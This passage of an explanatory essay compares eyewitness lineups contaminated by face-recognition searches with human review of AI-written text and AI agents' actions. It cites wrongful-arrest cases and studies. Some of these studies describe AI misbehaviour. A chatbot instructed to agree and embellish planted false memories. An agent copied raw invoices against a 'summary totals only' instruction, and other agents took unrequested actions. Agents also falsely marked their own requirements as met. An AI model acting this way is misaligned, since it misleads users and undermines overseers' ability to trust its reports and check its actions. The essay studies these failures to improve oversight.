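Insurance Journal (2025) reported that an officer chose five lineup fillers by hand and that the carjacking victim picked Woodruff. According to the ACLU, the fillers looked much less like the woman in the video than Woodruff did. The application for an arrest warrant connected Woodruff to the crime only through the face search and the lineup.

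In February 2023 police arrested Woodruff at home while she was getting children ready for school. She was eight months pregnant and spent 10 hours in jail, according to Michigan Public (2025). According to the ACLU's brief, the investigating officer testified that she realised the mistake as soon as she saw Woodruff in custody. Prosecutors dropped the charges. A federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit against the officer in August 2025.

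We can't tell how much the resemblance caused the victim's mistake, because the victim might have picked a wrong face from any lineup. But after the arrest, Detroit's police chief, James White, publicly acknowledged that going straight from a face search to a lineup can "taint" the lineup by presenting the person who looks most like the suspect. Detroit police had made the same mistake in 2019 with Michael Oliver, whom they held for three days. In all three of the city's known cases, the police sought a warrant based on a false match and a witness who had picked the same person.

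### Dillon, Lipps and Gatlin

The witness against Robert Dillon apparently knew the culprit's face well. Dillon's account comes from the *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his lawsuit against police in Florida, and no court has yet tested it. In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. A sergeant at another agency ran a face search, apparently with those photographs, and reported that Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, was "a 93% match on facial features".

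The restaurant's manager told police that the man was a regular customer. Two months later she looked at six photographs, one at a time and then all together, and picked Dillon. She wrote that she was "100% percent sure". The officer who showed her the photographs was not the lead investigator and may not have known which man was the suspect, but the lineup still contained a lookalike and not the culprit. Nobody showed the girl photographs.

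Wixted and Wells found that highly confident witnesses are usually right in fair lineups, but a lineup built around a lookalike is unfair, however well the officer runs it. The lead investigator told the judge that the manager had picked "the same subject" the sergeant had identified with face recognition. Dillon's lawyers call this "the same algorithmic error surfacing twice". Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charge. According to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful* (2026), the two Jacksonville agencies said they could not comment.

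US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee, at gunpoint in July 2025. She spent six months in jail and is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million*, 2026). She alleges that police treated the face-recognition match as sufficient grounds for an arrest, with no corroborating evidence (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*, 2026). If so, police went from a lead to an arrest without even the weak check of a lineup.

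Police in St. Louis arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, but his case became public only in January 2025. Delays like this make it hard to know how many such arrests there have been.

### Counting the wrongful arrests

In June 2026, the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) counted 15 known cases in the United States of wrongful arrest after a false face-recognition match. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number at "over a dozen". In more than half of the 15, according to Dillon's complaint, a witness picked the innocent person from a photo lineup. In some of the others, a police officer visually confirmed the match.

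The total has probably risen since June. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes how police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024 after a face search. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. His lawsuit is in Kentucky, which is not among the ten states on the ACLU's list, and Dillon's complaint does not name him, so adding him would bring the total to 16.

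Sources also differ in what they count. Excluding a disputed case from 2015, Dillon's complaint names 14 people, including Dillon. None of their cases involved Nevada police, yet the ACLU's list of states includes Nevada. The fifteenth person may be Jason Killinger, who was arrested in Reno after a match by a casino's system, according to *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026). A count of only the searches run by police would leave him out.

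The disputed case is Willie Allen Lynch's. Police in Jacksonville arrested him over a fifty-dollar drug deal. Lynch said the software had matched him wrongly, but he could not get enough information before his trial to challenge the search. A strict count would exclude him because nobody has established that he was innocent.

Any count is also out of date when it is published. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman wanted in Maryland, in June 2021, but her case did not become public until April 2026. More arrests from 2024 and 2025 may therefore still come to light.

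### Why nobody can compute an error rate

We can't tell how often arrests after a face search are wrong, because we don't know how many such arrests there have been or how many were of innocent people. These numbers are unavailable mainly because police often don't disclose that they ran a search. In 2024 *The Washington Post* obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in which police in 15 states had used face recognition. In a passage quoted by the ACLU, the *Post* reported that the authorities "routinely failed to inform defendants".

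A person who doesn't know about the search cannot report that it was wrong. Someone who proves an alibi may go free believing that a witness simply made a mistake, and the case will count as an ordinary eyewitness error. Others, without an alibi, may plead guilty. The 15 known cases are therefore a minimum.

We can't get an error rate by dividing the known cases by the number of searches either. In his original complaint (*Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint*, 2026), Dillon put the number of searches on Florida's statewide system at more than 8,000 a month, or roughly 100,000 a year. We can't compare the 15 known errors with that figure, though they would look negligible beside it, because most of them happened in other states and many searches never lead to an arrest. Garvie (2023), writing in a magazine for defence lawyers, concludes that the reliability of face recognition as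 investigators use it "remains unknown".

We can't estimate how often witnesses mistakenly identify a lookalike from the known cases, because they are not a fair sample. When a witness rejects the lookalike in a lineup, the police may drop the lead, and the case never becomes known. Perhaps most witnesses reject the lookalike. As part of the Williams settlement, Detroit agreed to an audit of every case since 2017 in which its police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. The audit could at least provide a total for one city against which to compare the known mistakes.

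Non-disclosure also affects individual defendants. A lawyer, judge or juror who knows only that a witness picked the suspect has no reason to think that the suspect is a lookalike. In the invented example, they would give the pick a ratio of 12 when the correct ratio is 2.4.

### The police case for face searches as leads

Police defend face searches by arguing that a lead can often be wrong and still be useful, as long as somebody checks it. In the Dillon case, the lead investigator had already tried booking photographs, the local sex offender register and a bulletin to nearby agencies. The face search produced the first possible suspect in six weeks.

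Face searches also have successes. One helped to convict a man of offences involving child sexual abuse images, in the case that opens Fitzgerald's slides. The UK test described earlier showed that the software is very accurate on good photographs. Without it, police would still look for people who resemble the culprit, using sketches, bulletins and other officers' memories, and some of those suspects would also be innocent lookalikes.

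On this view, the wrongful arrests result from poor investigation, not from the search. The sheriff of Pinellas County, whose office runs Florida's statewide system, was a defendant in Dillon's original lawsuit but is not named in the amended version. His office told ABC News that its training describes the system as "an investigative tool only" and that "Facial recognition results are never 'matches'". It said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to treat Dillon's appearance in the results as grounds for an arrest, and that any liability for doing so rests with the officer.

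This is a good defence of searching, but a less convincing defence of the usual rule that police must not arrest anyone on a search result alone. Jacksonville Beach already had such a rule in its written policy, which called results "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to determine identity themselves. An officer who follows a search with a lineup can believe in good faith that this satisfies the policy. The *First Amended Complaint* points out that the policy did not explain what evidence would count as independent. Draft guidance from a forensic working group now advises against using an eyewitness as the only corroboration.

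Evidence unrelated to the suspect's face is a much better check. Suppose, again with invented rates, that phone records would place a guilty suspect near the scene 80% of the time and an innocent one 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 40, and it is the same for a lookalike as for anyone else, because resembling the thief does not affect where a person's phone was.

Such evidence can also clear a suspect. The investigator in Dillon's case asked for licence plate records, which showed neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county during the three days around the incident. Dillon could have travelled in another car, so the records did not prove his innocence. But the manager had described the culprit as a regular customer, and Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. According to the complaint, the investigator left all of this out of the warrant application.

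## Does the same thing happen when people review AI-written text and AI agents' actions?

People who check AI-written text or approve an AI agent's actions miss many errors, often while feeling confident. But a missed error does not prove that a suggestion changed the reviewer's judgment. The task may be too hard, the screen may leave out information the reviewer needs, or the reviewer may have stopped reading. The clearest evidence of contamination comes from people who must rely on memory, as eyewitnesses do.

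### Chatbots that question witnesses

The wording of a question can change how people remember an event. In an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, people watched a film of a car accident and then estimated the cars' speed. Their estimates depended on which verb the question used, such as "hit", "bumped" or "contacted".

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), co-written by Loftus, tested whether a chatbot can have a similar effect. The researchers showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. A control group then went straight to a memory test. The other three groups first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

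One group answered the questions on an online form, and another answered them in a chat with a chatbot that followed a fixed script. The last group talked to a chatbot built on a language model, which also commented on their answers. The researchers had instructed it to agree with the participant and reinforce the answer. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, the chatbot confirmed the answer, explained how useful the footage of the car would be and praised their attention to detail.

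The table shows how many of the five false details each group accepted in the memory test, on average, and again a week later.

| Before the memory test | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Misleading questions on a form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Misleading questions from a scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Misleading questions from a chatbot that agreed | 36.4% | 36.8% |

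The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the form, so talking to a machine seems to have mattered little. The agreement and embellishment did more harm. They resemble the remark "Good, you identified the suspect", but they also affected what people remembered of the crime. People who talked to the agreeable chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as the control group, and they remained more confident than that group a week later. Confidence in true memories did not differ between the two groups.

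The chatbot's effect lasted, but the gap between the chatbot and control groups shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16 over a week because the control group's mistakes nearly doubled.

The researchers wrote the false details and told the model to agree, so the experiment shows what a suggestive chatbot can do, but not how often an ordinary one does it. The instruction is somewhat realistic, because language models already tend to agree with their users, which is called sycophancy. No group faced a human interviewer who gave the same praise, so we can't tell whether the chatbot misled people more than a suggestive detective would have. Chan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot that gave people wrong information before a memory test misled them about as much as a person did.

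### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Some US police officers now start their reports from an AI draft. Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) describes the usual process. The officer uploads body-camera audio, speech recognition software transcribes it, and a language model writes a narrative from the transcript. The officer then edits the draft and checks its accuracy. The best-known product is Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon.

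Fortune (2024) reported on an Oklahoma City police sergeant who used such a tool after a search for suspects. In eight seconds, it produced a report that would normally have taken him 30 to 45 minutes to write, and he called the report "100% accurate". It included another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car, which the sergeant did not remember hearing.

The sergeant could not have checked that detail against his memory. If the recording is clear, the draft made the report more complete. But if a lawyer asks him a year later what he heard that night, he may remember the colour of the car and forget that he learned it from the draft. A draft could also cause him to leave things out. Audio does not capture a man silently reaching for his waistband, and an officer who starts from a finished draft may not think to add it.

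The difference matters in court because the legality of a stop or search depends partly on what the officer knew at the time. A remark that the microphone picked up but the officer missed cannot have been a reason for the search. In *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, the law professor Andrew Ferguson (2025) argues that legal standards such as probable cause have always rested on officers' own detailed accounts, and that AI drafts now replace these with "generative suspicion". Prosecutors and judges use police reports to decide on charges, detention before trial, plea bargains and sentences. Ferguson expects the greatest changes in minor cases, which get little further investigation. Jay Stanley (2024), a policy analyst at the ACLU, also raises the problem of memory, along with bias and secrecy, and concludes that police should not use the technology.

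Police faced a similar question when body cameras were new. According to the legal scholarship site Jotwell's review of Ferguson's article, policymakers debated whether officers should watch their footage before writing a report, since it might contaminate their recollections. An AI draft goes further than the footage by giving the officer a written account of events.

Research has not yet established these claims about officers' memories. Researchers have mostly tested whether the drafts are fast and good. The ACLU of Oregon cites an early study in which the products saved officers no time. It also describes a newer study in which 92 senior officers, with an average of 22 years' experience approving reports, assessed 80 reports, including 20 drafted with Draft One. The ACLU takes the results as more evidence that the benefits may be illusory. Neither study measured what officers remembered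 before and after they read a draft.

The experiment by Chan and colleagues makes contamination plausible, but an officer's situation differs from that of their participants. The officer took part in the event and can replay the recording, and nobody has told the software to plant false details. The software still makes mistakes. According to Criminal Legal News, prosecutors in King County, Washington, stopped accepting AI-assisted narratives in 2024 after a Draft One report wrongly placed an officer at a crime scene. This shows that a draft can be badly wrong, but not that it changed anyone's memory.

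Real reports are unlikely to settle the question. The digital rights group EFF found that it is often impossible to tell whether the AI or the officer wrote a given part of a Draft One report. Researchers could instead stage an incident for officers, add a few false details to the drafts that some of them read, and test everyone's memory later.

Vendors and police emphasise the time saved. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, thinks Draft One could free up 25% of an officer's time, according to Techdirt. Both groups can also point out that the officer has to verify the draft, and that unaided memory is unreliable too. The argument about memory is a good one if the report is only meant to record what happened. It is weaker if a court treats the report as the officer's own recollection, supported by the recording, because the court is then counting the same audio twice.

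The risk also depends on the product. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* notes that in some systems officers supply the information themselves, so they must recall the incident before they read about it. About three quarters of US police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and few of those agencies have anyone who can evaluate these differences.

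### Checking labels and facts

Most people who review AI-written material can look at the source as they work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. On each of ten screens, participants saw a table and a figure and judged whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, and they measured performance on the last seven, four of which were wrong.

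Participants caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors they could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counts as an emission.

Half of the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the others, so they accepted more wrong ones but rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy hardly differed (68% against 66%). Some of them probably accepted figures they doubted, to avoid the extra work. That is bad for the organisation, but it is not contamination, because the reviewer's opinion of the figure has not changed.

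People with a favourable attitude to AI accepted more wrong figures. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no clear effect. People whose first three figures were all wrong were not clearly warier afterwards than people whose first three were all right.

This experiment had no group that filled in the values without seeing suggested figures, so we can't tell whether the suggestions caused the misses. Someone who accepted a wrong figure because they misunderstood the rules might have written down the same figure unaided.

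Beck and colleagues also criticise the common practice of measuring the quality of such work by how often reviewers agree. If the reviewers all saw the same suggestion, they may agree because of it. This may have happened in a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), where four people read the same AI-written critique of a research paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The average barely changed, but the gap between the highest and lowest rating fell from five points to one. With only four people this could be chance, and they may also have agreed because the critique made accurate points. Still, an editor who saw the new ratings would think that four reviewers had agreed independently.

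*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared assisted and unassisted reviewers as they judged whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were factually accurate. A second AI checked the same sentences and was right 87.7% of the time. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted reviewers was right 71.3% of the time.

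The researchers then gave people ten forms of help with the difficult sentences. When the screen showed the AI's label, explanation and confidence, people relied on the AI too much. When it showed only search results and quotations, they did better on sentences the AI judged correctly and no worse on those it got wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when people with this kind of help judged the difficult sentences and the AI judged the rest.

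This suggests that the AI's verdict does more harm than the research behind it, even though the AI also chose the quotations. A lineup has a similar advantage when the officer can't reveal whom the police suspect. But as the reviewers gained practice, the quotations stopped helping, and some of the more leading forms of help made the reviewers less accurate.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar asymmetry on 122 questions where an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's top answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions the AI got right, but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it got wrong. The paper treats this as a sign of overreliance. That may be correct, but the lack of a gain is weaker evidence than a drop in accuracy would be. If the AI's answers had contaminated people's judgment, we would expect people who saw them to do worse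 on those 76 questions than people who saw none.

### Persuasive answers that are wrong

AI developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. If raters reward answers that are convincing but wrong, training will produce more of them. The problem grows as models' answers draw on more knowledge than the raters have. Researchers call work on this problem scalable oversight.

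In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions that most could not answer, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first recorded their guess and how likely they thought it was to be right. They then questioned a language model, GPT-3.5, which they knew to be right most of the time. The model's answer was right on three of each participant's four questions.

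Because participants recorded a guess first, we can compare how far they moved with how far they should have moved. Someone with no idea of the answer who learns that a 75% accurate model favours A should multiply the odds of A by 0.75/0.25, or 3. On average, participants multiplied the odds of the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Their deference was therefore mostly reasonable, and the conversation gave them some sense of when to doubt the model. But they were not useful as a check, because they ended up right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone.

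Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers moved less towards the model's choice and were more accurate when that choice was wrong, but they were not significantly more accurate overall.

In a second experiment, participants read long answers by GPT-4 and then researched them online. Afterwards they were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. This may be because a wrong answer often contains many true statements, which a search confirms. A reviewer can then honestly say that everything they looked up was correct.

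More capable models may be harder to judge. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Khan and others in which an AI adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. The stronger the adviser, the more often judges agreed with it and the less accurate their judgments were. The set-up is pessimistic, since real models don't argue for the wrong answer that often. Today's models are far better than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they would make fewer mistakes on these questions, but reviewers might find the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

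Language models can persuade people of a claim whether or not it is true. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a language model then argued for or against it. The model could increase people's belief in the theory as well as reduce it. However, the participants were talking with the model, not checking an answer against a source.

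### Approving what an agent does

AI agents that write code, send emails or make purchases often ask for permission before they act. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suggests that many users approve requests without reading them.

The approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer distinguishes dangerous requests from safe ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but lets through about 29 of the 30 dangerous ones. To tell the two reviewers apart, we need to know how often each approves dangerous requests and how often each approves safe ones.

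Other figures also suggest that users don't agree to everything. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer steps individually but interrupted the agent more often. So someone who has stopped reading permission requests may still be watching the work.

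Anthropic also replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command to see whether the user would notice. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the requests with an automated check, and the testers were not risking their own projects. Even so, the low refusal rate suggests that most testers were not reading the requests carefully. The decline looks more like fatigue or habit than a change in what people considered dangerous.

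Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured both the rates we need. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

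Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to judge six safe and six unsafe requests. Each successive screen gave more information or organised it better. The final column shows the likelihood ratio of an approval, which is the approval rate for safe requests divided by the rate for unsafe ones.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Likelihood ratio |
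|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 1.7 |
| The exact details of the action | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 2.1 |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 2.7 |
| The same facts, with the action's overall effect stated | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 3.6 |

With the ordinary short description, people approved more than half of the unsafe requests, so an approval was only weak evidence that a request was safe. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, which suggests that they gave many of the bad approvals because they knew too little. The further gain from organising the facts was too uncertain to rely on. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than in normal use, so people at work may be less suspicious than these volunteers.

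*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes the same weakness in real incidents. Human review contributed to the incident in 105 of the 290 reports it analyses. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not how it would affect the user's files. For example, a command that runs a set-up script looks routine whatever the script contains.

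It can also be unclear which approvals are mistakes. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action approved 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the others. But 88% of these participants approved an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling. Many people may have wanted the call, so approving it was not necessarily a mistake.

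Another group in Yan's study set general rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me", and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. They received fewer requests than the first group, so fatigue from repeated requests does not explain why they approved more.

### When the agent reports on its own work

An agent's account of its own work resembles a suggestive remark more than a bare permission request does, because it includes a claim that the work is correct. In the last of three small studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly. The employees used a standard record of the agent's steps for half of the tasks. For the other half, they used a new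 screen that also listed the task's requirements, with a green tick beside each one the agent had marked as met, even if the agent was wrong.

People found errors faster with the new screen, and their accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% on the standard screen, too small a difference to mean much. On the standard screen, people who accepted an answer were more confident when it was right (5.05 out of 7) than when it was wrong (3.64). On the new screen, the figures were 4.71 and 4.82, so confidence no longer helped to separate correct approvals from mistaken ones. Confirming feedback can also make eyewitnesses' confidence a worse guide to their accuracy. The figures are rough because the study had only 12 people, and the green ticks were only one of several changes to the screen.

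A passing test can reassure a reviewer in much the same way. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were only slightly more confident when they succeeded.

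Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they fixed the defect, though some of that time must have gone into the repair. They did best straight after a task where the checks had visibly failed, fixing 12 of 24 hidden defects. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. That last result comes from only six people, so we can't say how quickly alertness normally fades.

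Everyone who reviewed the faulty code in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment saw it pass the checks, so we don't know how many would have found the defects otherwise. To measure contamination, researchers would have to keep the agent's work the same and vary only what the reviewer learns about it, as Howard and colleagues did when they put random labels on pairs of faces. For example, researchers could use Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' screen to show some reviewers a green tick beside a requirement the agent had failed to meet, and show others the same requirement with no tick.

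## Where does the comparison between a witness and a reviewer fail?

Reviewers work under different conditions from witnesses, so a safeguard that helps in a police lineup may be useless to them or even cause mistakes. Some differences make reviewers less likely than witnesses to make mistakes, and others make them more likely to.

### Looking at the material again

Once a suggestion has altered a witness's memory of a face, nobody can restore it, and nobody else has the same memory to consult. Police and courts therefore depend heavily on a written record of what the witness said first, which no later test can recover. BBC Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* describes a 2025 analysis by the psychologist John Wixted of more than 900 exonerations in which a witness had made a mistaken identification in court. Wixted's team found a report of the first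 identification in 208 of these cases. Only 18 involved a confident misidentification. In the other 190, the witness had first done something else, such as picking a filler or saying that the suspect was not in the lineup.

A reviewer can usually go back to the image, the document or the log. This helps less if the same person looks again, because they still know what the AI answered. In a 2002 experiment by Bressan and Dal Martello, which Stewart and Kukucka describe, people judged how alike an adult and a child looked, with photographs of both in front of them the whole time. They saw more resemblance if they believed the two were related, and this belief affected their ratings more than whether the two were in fact related.

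Reviewers can't reliably correct for such an influence by trying, because they often don't know it occurred. *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?* (Thompson, 2011) describes a study in which people compared four pairs of socks. They tended to prefer whichever pair was furthest to the right, but denied that its position had influenced them and credited its quality.

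A better remedy is to bring in a fresh reviewer who has not seen the AI's answer. Police can't replace a witness in this way. If the fresh reviewer disagrees with the first, that does not prove the AI misled the first. In a study that Thompson cites in the 2023 paper on decision thresholds, even fingerprint examiners who saw the same prints again reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time.

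Job titles are a poor guide to who has this advantage. The contractor who picked Robert Williams from a Detroit lineup did not have to rely on memory. Kovera (2024) notes in *Expert Report of Dr. Margaret Bull Kovera* that the contractor had a still from the shop's video in view while she studied the photographs, and took seven minutes to choose. The police could therefore have given the task to someone else. A police officer who edits an AI draft of a report seems to be a reviewer, but is a witness to whatever the body camera did not record.

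A reviewer also has to look again in time to prevent harm. After an AI agent has deleted someone's files, a reviewer can reread the log and see the mistake, but rereading it won't restore the files.

### Advice that is better than the reviewer

If an officer glances at the fourth photograph, the witness learns whom the police suspect but nothing about the culprit's face. The glance could still make the witness right more often, because a witness who always picked the suspect would never pick a filler, whom the police know to be innocent, and would be right whenever the suspect was guilty. But the police would learn nothing from the pick, because they already knew whom they suspected.

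An AI's answer, by contrast, usually comes from the same material that the reviewer is judging, and it may be better than the reviewer's own answer. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) compare published error rates in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*. On good images, face recognition software falsely matched 0.0001% of the time and missed 0.06% of true matches, while fingerprint examiners falsely matched 0.1% of the time and missed 7.5% of true matches. In their own experiment, with computer-generated faces, the software missed more matches as the images became blurred or lost resolution. They conclude that it was still more accurate than many traditional forensic methods.

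These figures make a police search look more accurate than it is, because the software in the experiment searched only 167 faces and returned only those above a set threshold. If the published false-match rate of 0.0001% applies to each comparison, a search of five million faces would produce about five false matches.

Kleider-Offutt, Stevens and colleagues (2024) compared software with witnesses in *Application of artificial intelligence to eyewitness identification*. They showed 237 people six videos of real crimes, three clear and three unclear. After each video and a short distraction task, participants looked for the culprit in a lineup of six photographs. FaceNet, an open-source face recognition system, was given the same lineups and compared each photograph with frames from the video. The last column of the table shows the share of guilty suspects picked, divided by the share of innocent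 suspects picked.

| Who judged, and from what | Picked the guilty suspect | Picked the innocent suspect | Likelihood ratio of a pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, clear videos | 43% | 11% | 3.9 |
| Software, unclear videos | 39% | 15% | 2.6 |
| People, clear videos | 34% | 15% | 2.3 |
| People, unclear videos | 24% | 28% | 0.9 |

The software was significantly better than people at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones. After an unclear video, a person's pick was no evidence of guilt. But the software could compare the video with the lineup, while people had only their memory of the video, so the experiment doesn't show that software would beat a reviewer who could see both on a screen. The lineups were also easier than a police search, because a search of millions of photographs would find much closer lookalikes. Other people had rated how much the lineup faces resembled the culprit,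 and the average ratings were only about 17 to 35 out of 100.

The software was right every time it found the strongest resemblance. Kleider-Offutt and colleagues suggest that police might give priority to such matches if other studies repeat the result. The perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers counted many frames from the same six videos, and one or two easily recognised faces could account for much of it.

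### What hiding the answer costs

Hiding a good AI's answer from the person who makes the final decision will lead to fewer correct decisions. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, people would have made 8 fewer correct decisions in every 100 without the system's answers.

An organisation can avoid this loss by keeping both the reviewer's independent judgment and the AI's answer, then comparing them. In the earlier invented example, where the reviewer is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, both are right in 56 of every 100 cases and they disagree in 38. If the organisation follows the AI whenever they disagree, it will be right in 80 cases, no better than using the AI alone.

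The reviewer contributes mainly by identifying the 38 cases that need more work. If a more thorough check settles 30 of those correctly, the organisation will be right in 86 cases. But if the reviewer sees the AI's answer first and often adopts it, many of the disagreements will disappear, and the organisation will have no reason to check those cases. Extra checks take time, so checking disagreements makes most sense when mistakes are serious.

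### AI help in judging witnesses

An AI suggestion can also counteract an existing bias. People tend to believe a confident witness less if the witness mentions a visible feature ("I remember his eyes") than if the witness simply claims recognition ("I remember him"), a bias psychologists call the featural justification effect.

Kelso, Grabman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assistance Mitigate Biased Evaluations of Eyewitness Identifications?*, asked 1,010 people to rate how likely lineup identifications were to be correct. Some participants had no help, while others saw an AI's estimate of the same probability, either alone or in one of two more elaborate formats. The AI's help eliminated bias in the ratings of people who considered it very useful, but the bias remained strong among those who distrusted it.

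This doesn't show that persuading people to trust the AI would remove their bias, since the researchers did not control who found it useful. People who were already inclined to agree with its estimates may have rated it as more useful. It is also unclear how much anyone's reasoning improved. If the AI does not mark witnesses down for mentioning a feature, anyone who copies its estimates will also stop doing so, whether or not they understand why.

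The witnesses' identifications in the experiment were all correct and made with high confidence, and the AI's estimates ranged only from 63% to 86%. Participants therefore never judged a witness who was highly confident and wrong. Such witnesses cause the worst mistakes, according to co-author David Dobolyi in University of Colorado Boulder's *How AI can enhance the accuracy of eyewitness identification* (2024).

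Kelso (2024), in *Can AI-Assistance Improve Evaluations of Eyewitness Lineup Identifications?*, reports a further experiment that included mistaken identifications. The AI helped people tell correct identifications from incorrect ones when the witness mentioned a feature or claimed recognition, but not when the witness said only that the face was familiar. In the first two cases, hiding the AI's estimate would have made people worse at judging the identifications.

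### The dispute over useful context

Forensic scientists argued about whether to hide useful information from examiners long before they had AI. In 1894 William Hagan, who wrote a treatise on examining documents, advised that an examiner should preferably not know what result the client wanted. More recently, Keith Inman and Norah Rudin described laboratories that had run useless or even harmful tests because the analysts misunderstood the case. Inman and Rudin wanted forensic scientists to know as much as possible, though they later accepted the need for blind procedures in some circumstances.

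The dispute has revived in recent years. Undark's *When does context become bias?* (2025) reports that skeptics of the broad approach argue that a modern crime scene produces more information than one person can assess, and that scientists now know much more about the risk of bias.

The two sides agree that an examiner needs some facts, such as the surface a fingerprint came from. They disagree about facts that have no bearing on how the prints should look, such as a DNA result. In a 2020 review, Curley and colleagues argued that such facts may sometimes help examiners reach the right answer. They cited research by Stevenage and Bennett suggesting that fingerprint examiners can become more reliable when they know the DNA result. In *Commentary on Curley et al. Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions*, Thompson (2020) replied that their idea of relevance was confused, and that the National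 Commission on Forensic Science already had a clear test for which facts are relevant to the task.

The Commission's test does not refute the claim about accuracy. The criminalist's paradox, which Sikorski and Gebharter discuss, is a better reply. Knowing the DNA result may help the examiner, but a judge who receives both the DNA result and the examiner's result will then count part of the DNA result twice.

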